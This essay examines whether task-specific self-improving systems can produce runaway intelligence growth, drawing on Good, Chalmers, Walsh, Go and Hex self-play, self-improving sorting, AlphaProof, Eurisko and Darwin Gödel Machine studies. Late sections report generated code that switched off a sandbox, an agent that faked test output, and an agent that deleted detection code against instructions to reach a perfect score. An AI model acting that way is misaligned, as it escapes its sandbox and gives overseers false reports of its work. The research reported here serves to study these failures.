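# Can task-specific learning systems produce runaway intelligence growth?

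## The claim of runaway intelligence growth

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines improve their own ability to make improvements, fast enough to fit years of progress into months or less. The classic arguments for an explosion usually concern a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can do. Many of the systems that already improve themselves are far narrower. A program for playing Go, sorting lists or proving theorems can raise its score by training on games, code or proofs that it produced itself. It takes some care to work out what the classic arguments imply for a program with a single skill.

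The claim depends largely on the distinction between self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. A self-improving system raises its own score using data, code or designs it has made. In recursive self-improvement, the system also becomes better at making further improvements. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, illustrates the difference with computer memory. A system that buys more of the same type of memory will perform better but will be no better at improving itself. For the improvement to be recursive, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

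### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

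Good left implicit why a machine that designs better than people do could also design a machine better than itself. People can design the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer can design a better one, and the next machine can go further still for the same reason. This process continues only if each machine actually does what it is able to do. The argument also leaves open how large each step is and how long it takes.

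Good addressed two objections. In a science fiction story he mentions, a machine refused to design its successor because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person wouldn't be worth building, because people can produce human brains more easily by having children. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

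Neither reply addresses the assumption that matters most for a narrow system, which is that the machine is better than people at designing machines. Good's machine meets this condition because it is defined as better at everything. For a machine that surpasses everyone at just one activity, the argument works only if that activity is designing such machines or brings skill at designing them.

### Chalmers's version

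The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument in numbered premises in *The Singularity*, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

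1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

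Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems which is itself easy for people to improve, so that it yields more intelligent ones. Copying a brain in software is not obviously such a method, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is not more intelligent. He finds machine learning, in which a program acquires its skill from data or experience, more promising. If it produces the first AI, researchers can probably soon improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. In a later response to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers explains that the method need not extend without limit, but only from AI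 to AI+, after which he expects the more intelligent systems to find new methods.

The third premise repeats Good's argument and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that made it, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the series. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

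Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults in this example. It comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that high returns will last through many rounds of improvement. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right. They undercut this argument for the thesis but don't show that the thesis is false. Chalmers himself says that his case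 may depend largely on the thesis and that he has no knockdown argument for it.

A teacher in one of his audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow, but nobody expects one. A teacher who is 10% better than a colleague does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits the whole series. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot make an intelligence explosion likely. The case for one has to rest on facts about how machines get better at making machines.

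The most useful part of Chalmers's paper for narrow systems is a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It assumes a self-amplifying capacity, G, such that people can build a system with more G than they have, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. It also assumes a second capacity, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. G might be programming skill, and H some kind of reasoning. Chalmers adds that the process could begin with a system well below human level, as long as it could make a better version of itself and that version could do the same. He regards it as an open question whether any system less intelligent than humans can do this.

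### What the singularity thesis adds

People often use "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as synonyms, as Chalmers does, but the singularity thesis is a larger claim. Thorstad takes his definition from Eden, Moor and colleagues (2012), in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, in this case machine intelligence, will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

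In the version Thorstad examines, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Some critics doubt that general intelligence is a single thing or that the concept applies to machines. Even if they are wrong, whether the growth counts as an explosion depends on the scale used to measure it. Chalmers concedes that a measure on which intelligence explodes will almost certainly have a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it does not. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of who or what is more intelligent.

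"Accelerated" also usually means more than growth at a constant rate. Something that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and something that doubles every two years takes twenty. Thorstad observes that most authors have meant faster growth than this, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The growth must also last, since advocates of the thesis typically picture machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and in control of humanity's future.

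One of the three parts can be true without the others. If a chess program's playing strength doubled in a month, then in a week, then in a day, its growth would be accelerating, but little else in the world would change. A break in history requires growth in abilities that change what people and machines can do outside the game.

### How learning systems learn

A learning system is a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A modern system can have billions of them. During training, the program produces an output, and a training procedure scores it against data or a reward, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make better outputs more likely. After many repetitions, the parameters encode the skill. The training procedure is separate code written by people. A task-specific system is a learning system built and scored for one task.

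In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. People have to supply a way of scoring what happened, but not the correct action in advance. Good already expected his machine to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with instruction much like a child's.

A language model is a learning system that first learns to predict the next word or part of a word across a very large body of writing. Developers usually then train it further, for instance to answer questions or write programs. Good also thought that his machine would have to handle ordinary language very well, so that an instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

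Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. More compute allows a larger network, more data or more attempts at a problem, so a program's score can rise without any change to how it learns.

### Walsh's objection

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway growth would follow. He gave arguments about speed of thought and computational complexity. He also argued that believers in a singularity confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task, and he ranked this argument among the strongest.

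In a chess program, for example, the parameters determine which moves the program prefers, and the training algorithm determines how the parameters change after each game. After a million games against itself, the parameters are very different and the program may beat every human alive, but the training algorithm is unchanged. The program can't alter the algorithm because it can only output chess moves and assessments of positions. As the program gets stronger, it also gives itself stronger opponents to learn from. This feedback improves the experience the algorithm works on without changing the algorithm.

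Walsh's evidence came from speech and image recognition, where neural networks had recently made large gains. He attributed those gains mainly to bigger data sets and deeper networks, which needed more processing power. Getting better at recognising speech had not improved the learning algorithms; human researchers had done that, with difficulty. He saw a similar pattern in people, who find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

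Walsh was responding to Chalmers's remark that researchers could soon improve the learning algorithm behind a first AI, but the two are partly discussing different things. In Chalmers's second premise, people make the improvements. Against that premise, Walsh can say only that progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially rapid nor easy, which hardly rules out a modest improvement within decades. His objection is stronger against the third premise, where the machines have to make the improvements themselves. The objection is that skill at a task such as recognising speech does not bring skill at designing learning algorithms. A system whose one task is to write or improve such algorithms would be a different case.

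Yampolskiy replies to Walsh that a superintelligent system is by definition better than humans in all domains, including engineering, computer science and AI research. If intelligence can be improved, he argues, such a system will improve it, up to whatever limits physics and theory set. He grants that this possibility remains speculative, and that Walsh's point is therefore probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion. The reply works for Good's machine because it repeats Good's definition. It does not apply to the chess program, which is better than humans at chess but not at engineering or AI research.

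### What a single-task system would need

Together, these arguments imply four conditions that a single-task system would have to meet to produce runaway intelligence growth. The first is room to improve. Yampolskiy gives checkers as an example of a task with no room left, because the game has a complete solution and a program that plays it perfectly cannot get any better. Theorem proving leaves more room, since there is always a harder theorem.

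The system also needs a reliable way to measure improvement. It has to keep the changes that help and discard the rest, perhaps many thousands of times, and a faulty measure will let mistakes build up along with the gains. The rules of chess determine who won, but it is much less clear how to determine whether one general reasoner is better than another. Good refers to "better machines" without explaining how to identify them.

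The gains must also extend beyond the task. Chalmers describes this as a link between G and H, and he treats its strength as a substantive open question. He allows that the link could be indirect, since a capacity for design might have little to do with, say, scientific ability and still correlate with the capacity to build systems that have it.

Finally, each gain has to speed up the next one. The proportionality thesis does not guarantee this, because it concerns the size of the steps, not how long they take. To get the speedup, Chalmers also assumes that machines beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain. A single-task system may have no comparable source of speed. If each further 10% of skill requires twice as many training games as the last, and each game takes as long as before, its progress will slow down even though the steps never shrink.

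## How a system improves itself at one task, and where it stops

AlphaGo Zero is probably the best-known system that became good at one task by training on its own output. It plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Its predecessor, also built by Google's DeepMind, first learned to imitate human experts and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

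### One cycle of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before training, the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are useless.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game, rather than simply playing the move that the network rates highest. Each pass through the tree follows moves that have led to good positions, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a pass reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move that led there. After 1,600 passes, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program counts how often the search chose each available move. It turns these counts into a second set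 of probabilities, π, and uses them to pick its move.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but A loses a large group of stones five moves later. Early passes mostly follow A. Once they reach the loss, A's average falls and the search shifts to B, which might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 passes, or 75%. The search has corrected the network's first estimate by looking ahead, using the same network throughout.

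At the end of the game, the rules of Go determine the winner. The program labels every position from the game with the result, z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the parameters, θ, to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network's prediction gets closer to the actual result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those of the search. The third penalises large parameters, so that the network doesn't just memorise its training games. In the example, training makes the network more likely to suggest B straight away. The next search then starts from a better guess and can use its 1,600 passes to look further ahead.

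The search matters even after training. Silver and colleagues rated the finished program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games. Without search, the same network rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

The learning method and the network design stay fixed throughout training. People changed the design between versions, and those changes made a large difference. Silver and colleagues compared the new network with the kind used against Lee Sedol and found that a different type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and that combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

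### Training time and strength

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

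Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. A program that generates its own data therefore isn't limited to the skill of the people who would otherwise have supplied it.

In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*).

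| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | Won 61% of games |

These times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. They also depend on the set-up. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preprint of the work, gave 34 hours for Go instead of 13 days.

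DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network from random parameters for each of chess, shogi and Go, so nothing that AlphaZero learned about chess helped it to learn shogi. The chess network can't express a Go move, because its outputs stand for 4,672 possible chess moves, while a Go network needs 362 outputs, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The three systems shared a training algorithm, a general network design and most of their settings, all of which came from people.

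### The ceiling in Hex

Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in Go or chess, so nobody can say how close AlphaZero came to it. Hex is easier to study because a program called MoHex can play it perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. In Hex, the players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 Hex players on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, varying network size and training length. The paper set the rating of perfect play at zero, so every weaker player had a negative rating. Each player's strength followed a rough S-curve, staying near random play at first, then climbing, then levelling off.

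Players levelled off for two reasons. Some networks were too small to reach perfect play however long they trained, which fits Walsh's remark that learning algorithms often "top out" on a task. A larger network can fix that. The best players levelled off at zero because they had nothing left to learn. They played on a par with MoHex, and reaching that level on the 9-by-9 board took a little under three hours on a single graphics card. A better learning algorithm could not have taken them any higher, though it might have got them there sooner.

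On the rising part of the curve, each 500-point gain in Elo required ten times as much compute. On fixed hardware, a program that has trained for one day would need nine more days to gain 500 points and another ninety to gain the next 500.

This is partly an effect of the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. Jones found that a player with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins about two thirds of their games, or odds of two to one, so strength measured by the odds of winning grows roughly in proportion to compute. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. But even on this scale, a program on fixed hardware that doubles its strength between day one and day two will need until day four to double it again, and then until day eight. Runaway growth requires each doubling to take less time than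 the last.

Jones mentions a simple model that gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two thirds of the time. He suggests that training in Hex might build up a pool of strategies in the same way, although he treats the match as a coincidence until someone tests it in other games. If the model is right, it would explain why progress doesn't accelerate, because no draw improves the next one. Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength that might indicate a key insight and found none.

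Larger boards allow a higher level of skill, but reaching it takes more compute. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that rate continued from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, perfect play would require about 280 million times as much compute, or nearly 100,000 years on the same graphics card. This is an extrapolation, since Jones didn't test boards that large, but it suggests that a self-play program would run out of compute long before it played perfectly on a board of that size.

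### Gaps that self-play left in KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by much the same method as AlphaZero and is far stronger than any human professional in ordinary play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in those games. It could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters.

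The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, but it worked mainly when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture.

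This adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games, but it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

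An amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, so these players can't be ranked in a consistent order. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that such circles don't matter much, so a program's rating can rise steadily while it remains open to a simple attack. KataGo was vulnerable because it had learned from a limited range of positions, even though every training game was scored correctly under the rules of Go. When a program plays only against itself, neither side may ever try the strategy that would expose a mistake they share.

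KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at the same superhuman setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences:

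- KataGo's developers had continued to add attack positions to its training. A new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. That attack worked less well against deeper search. Another adversary used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
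- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one, trained with about a quarter of its compute, still won 42% of games at the same search setting.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the design behind most language models, and trained it from scratch to a professional level. It lost 78% of games to a version of the ring attack.

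The defences did make attacks harder. One adversary won 81% of games against the KataGo from the nine-round experiment at a low search setting, but only 4% when KataGo searched more deeply. Training against any fixed attack also took fairly little compute. But KataGo failed to learn the general idea of a vulnerable ring, which amateurs pick up easily. Small changes to the shape made almost no difference to a human defender but were enough to beat the program. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest training against more varied opponents or a much larger collection of attacks.

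In the January 2025 version of their paper, none of the defences held. KataGo's training has continued into 2026, and its software now supports transformers, but the transformer result gives little reason to expect that changing the network will be enough to stop the attacks. A higher rating wouldn't show that the weakness is gone either, because the program was already superhuman when the attacks first worked. The best test is to train a new adversary against the latest version.

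### An exact limit for sorting

Computer scientists have proved how far one kind of self-improvement can go in sorting. In *Self-Improving Algorithms* (2009), Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues studied a program that sorts many lists of n numbers from the same source. During a training phase, the program learns which values tend to appear in each place on the list. It then stays fixed and uses what it has learned to sort new lists faster.

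The possible gain depends on the entropy of the output order, H, which measures how unpredictable the correct order is. If p is the probability of a particular order, H is the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible orders. H is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues proved that if each key comes independently from its own fixed distribution, the trained program's average sorting time is at most a constant multiple of n + H. Any program that sorts by comparing keys can improve on this by at most a constant factor. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so it provides at most one bit of information, and the program needs at least H comparisons on average. It also has to spend some time on each of the n keys.

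A list of 1,024 keys has 1,024! possible orders (1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1). If all are equally likely, H is the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 8,769 bits. Merge sort, a standard method that involves no learning, never needs more than 9,217 comparisons to sort such a list. Training gains nothing here because there is no pattern to learn.

Now suppose the lists arrive almost in order. Only four separate pairs of neighbouring keys are uncertain, and each is equally likely to be in either order. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible orders, so H is 4 bits. The sum n + H falls from 9,793 to 1,028, which would make sorting roughly nine and a half times faster if the constant factors were equal. Almost all of the remaining time is spent handling the 1,024 keys, and further training cannot remove it.

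*A Generalization of Self-Improving Algorithms* (Cheng, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) summarises the result. The learning phase takes time of order n^(1+ε), and each later sort takes time of order (n + H)/ε, where ε is a positive number chosen by the user. A smaller ε shortens training but slows every later sort, and halving ε doubles the bound on sorting time.

The independence condition matters too. Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues showed that a sorter that could handle every possible source would need to store an exponentially large amount of data, even for sources with low entropy. Cheng and colleagues relaxed the condition somewhat by allowing groups of keys to depend on a shared hidden variable, if the dependence is well behaved.

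The sorter improves by exploiting regularities in its input. H is a property of the lists, so the sorter can't reduce H by getting better at sorting. If the source of the lists changes, the sorter may have to learn again, and skill at sorting one kind of list gives it no new way to learn about another.

### Formal mathematics has no perfect score

In formal mathematics, people or programs write proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. There is always a harder theorem, so the task has no equivalent of perfect play in Hex. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that uses a method inspired by AlphaZero to search for proofs in a language called Lean. A proof step is roughly like a move in a game, and the system succeeds when Lean accepts the complete proof.

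AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). A language model produced them by translating about a million problems written in ordinary language, according to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaProof then used reinforcement learning to find proofs.

Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The score matched that of a silver medallist. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the contest's hardest problem, according to the same DAIR.AI summary. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the result took several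 days of computation, whereas contestants have nine hours.

Developers now also use general language models to prove theorems, but AlphaProof is the closer comparison with AlphaZero because it only does proofs. In self-play, AlphaZero's opponent improves at the same rate as it does, so the games stay challenging, but a fixed collection of theorems doesn't get harder as AlphaProof improves. The system soon has little left to learn from the easy theorems, and it gets no reward for those it can't prove. Training on 80 million statements of varying difficulty postpones this problem, but a system that keeps improving will eventually need new statements that are hard enough to learn from but not too hard for it to prove.

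Even without a ceiling, a system may improve slowly. If each harder class of theorem takes ten times as much search as the last, progress on fixed hardware will slow down much as it did in Hex. The published results don't settle how the amount of search grows with difficulty. They come mainly from competition problems, which people design to have fairly short solutions, and Nature Asia notes that the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. AlphaProof could in principle prove a theorem about a better learning algorithm, but a person or another program would still have to put that algorithm into AlphaProof.

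## Programs that rewrite their own learning methods

AlphaZero, the self-improving sorter and AlphaProof all improve using methods that people wrote and the programs cannot change. Since the 1970s, researchers have also built programs that can change part of their own method. In principle, an improvement to such a program can make the next improvement easier to find. How far this goes depends on which parts the program can rewrite and how changes are evaluated.

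### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko because his earlier program, AM, had stopped finding anything new. AM explored elementary mathematics with about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic took an operation on two inputs and used the same input for both, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM started from simple concepts about sets, arrived at numbers, arithmetic and primes, and then slowed down. Its heuristics were better suited to sets than to the new concepts, and it could not write new heuristics.

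Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on. Each heuristic was a record with entries for when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth. One heuristic could therefore edit another, or itself. A heuristic's worth rose when it helped produce something valuable. Lenat also looked through the output and threw out what he considered useless.

In *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), Lenat describes winning a tournament of the science fiction game Traveller with a fleet he designed using the program. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko about 40%. He also describes a new heuristic whose worth rose almost to the maximum because it added its own name to the list of discoverers after other rules made a valuable discovery.

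Lenat and John Seely Brown explained the programs' limits in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). AM wrote its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small random change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics. As definitions get longer, more of the changes produce nonsense. Heuristics written in plain Lisp had the same problem, so Eurisko's success at rewriting its heuristics depended on a new notation, designed by Lenat, in which small changes made sense. Lenat concluded that programs had too little knowledge to learn much by themselves, and he soon moved on to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Almost all the evidence about Eurisko comes from his own reports, which describe useful results followed by a stall.

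### The Gödel machine

Eurisko had no guarantee that a change to its rules was an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical design that would have one. One process works on the machine's task while another searches for mathematical proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its current code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which gives the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

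The machine searches for new code and a proof that switching to it now gives more expected utility than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it switches. The new code can replace any part of the software, including the proof search.

The design is clever because it compares each rewrite with further searching. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected utility from 100 to 105, but the machine could expect 110 by searching for another hour. No valid proof can then show that switching now is better, so the machine keeps searching. This prevents it from taking a quick gain that closes off a larger one. The comparison also removes the need for a separate program to improve the improver, another to improve that one, and so on. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes the point that a single theorem covers all these levels at once.

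Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in a realistic setting, so there are no gains to measure. Logic limits what a system can prove about itself, and even apart from those limits, it is seldom possible to prove that a change would help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a change that sounds helpful, adding a test-running tool to a program that writes code. Whether the tool does help depends on how the underlying language model was trained, and a tool that suits one set-up may confuse the model in another, so the only practical way to find out is to try it.

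### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models made self-rewriting programs much easier to experiment with, because the changes they propose are more likely to make sense than random edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces a line of work from the Gödel machine to recent systems that still rewrite themselves but test changes instead of proving that they help.

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues described in 2023. It starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a program, so the researchers could run it on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well its improved programs performed on a set of tasks.

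With GPT-4 as the language model, the improver got better over a few rounds. GPT-4's output included several well-known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate good solutions. With the weaker GPT-3.5, repeated rounds made the improver worse on average. The loop was the same in both cases, so the result depended on the language model, which the loop could not change. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues said their system fell short of full recursive self-improvement. They also found that a small share of the generated code switched off the sandbox, the restricted environment for running untested programs.

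### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a complete coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed fixed, but the agent could edit the surrounding Python code that determines the model's tools and how it approaches a task.

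The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its score and fall with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reach zero.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes one new feature, and writes it into its code to make a new agent.
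3. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks. If it passes this stage it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200.
4. If the new agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 iterations over about two weeks. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The changes were ones a software engineer might make. For example, the agent became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace a specific piece of text without overwriting the rest. It also began to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best.

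To test whether self-improvement mattered, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. That version's early gains soon tapered off. The improved agents were therefore better than the original at producing further improvements, which is a modest form of recursive self-improvement. A second version, without the archive, also did worse than the full system. The best agent's ancestors included two agents that scored lower than their parents, so a system that always discarded such agents would not have found it.

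On Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, the best agent improved from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. A drop like this is expected when a search picks the highest scorer from dozens of agents on a small test, because part of the winner's lead is luck.

The improvements carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The agent that the system developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When the researchers replaced its language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent using the same model.

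These results provide little evidence about acceleration. Zhang, Hu and colleagues left open whether a longer run would keep improving, and a score capped at 100% is poorly suited to detecting runaway growth. They also kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed, and suggested that this might limit any acceleration.

### Faked test logs

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the system it developed with the University of British Columbia, reports that an agent's language model sometimes wrote text that looked like output from passing tests, though it had not run any. The text stayed in the agent's record of the task, so the agent went on as if its code had passed.

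The researchers tried to make the system fix this. They added markers that the agent's code printed whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained the markers, it was probably inventing tool use. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 based on these markers, over three tasks. After 150 iterations, one agent had reached 1.67 through legitimate changes. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications by deleting the code that printed the markers. The model still invented tool use, but the detection code could no longer identify it. The researchers had told the agents not to change the markers and had hidden the detection code from them. This kind of cheating was more common when they didn't hide the code.

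The SWE-bench results don't depend on the faked logs, because the benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code. The marker score was easier to corrupt because it relied on evidence printed by the program the agents were rewriting. Eurisko's worth scores had a similar weakness, since a heuristic could write its own name into the record used to reward it.

### Changing more of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine has another fixed part, the procedure that turns an agent's failures into an instruction for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* (2026) that people wrote this procedure and the agent can't edit it. The design also relies on the task being similar to self-modification. Getting better at coding helps an agent edit its own code, but getting better at writing poetry would not. Chalmers left open this question of whether gains in one skill carry over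 to another.

A hyperagent combines the program that does the task and the program that proposes changes in one body of code, and it can change both. It cannot change the language model, the tests or the method for selecting parent programs, which people set. On coding, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, with their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rising from 8.4% to 26.7% over 80 iterations. They did better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine on other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, where they reached 71% accuracy and it typically scored zero. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to this task by hand scored 59%, and its difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant.

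Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also directly measured the ability to improve agents. They froze an improvement procedure, let it generate agents for 50 iterations, and recorded how far the best new agent surpassed the starting one. The task was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, which none of the procedures had worked on before. The original procedure typically produced no improvement, but procedures that had developed on paper review and robot training produced substantial improvement. Based on a further test, the researchers attributed nearly all of the benefit to the procedure rather than to task skills that came with it.

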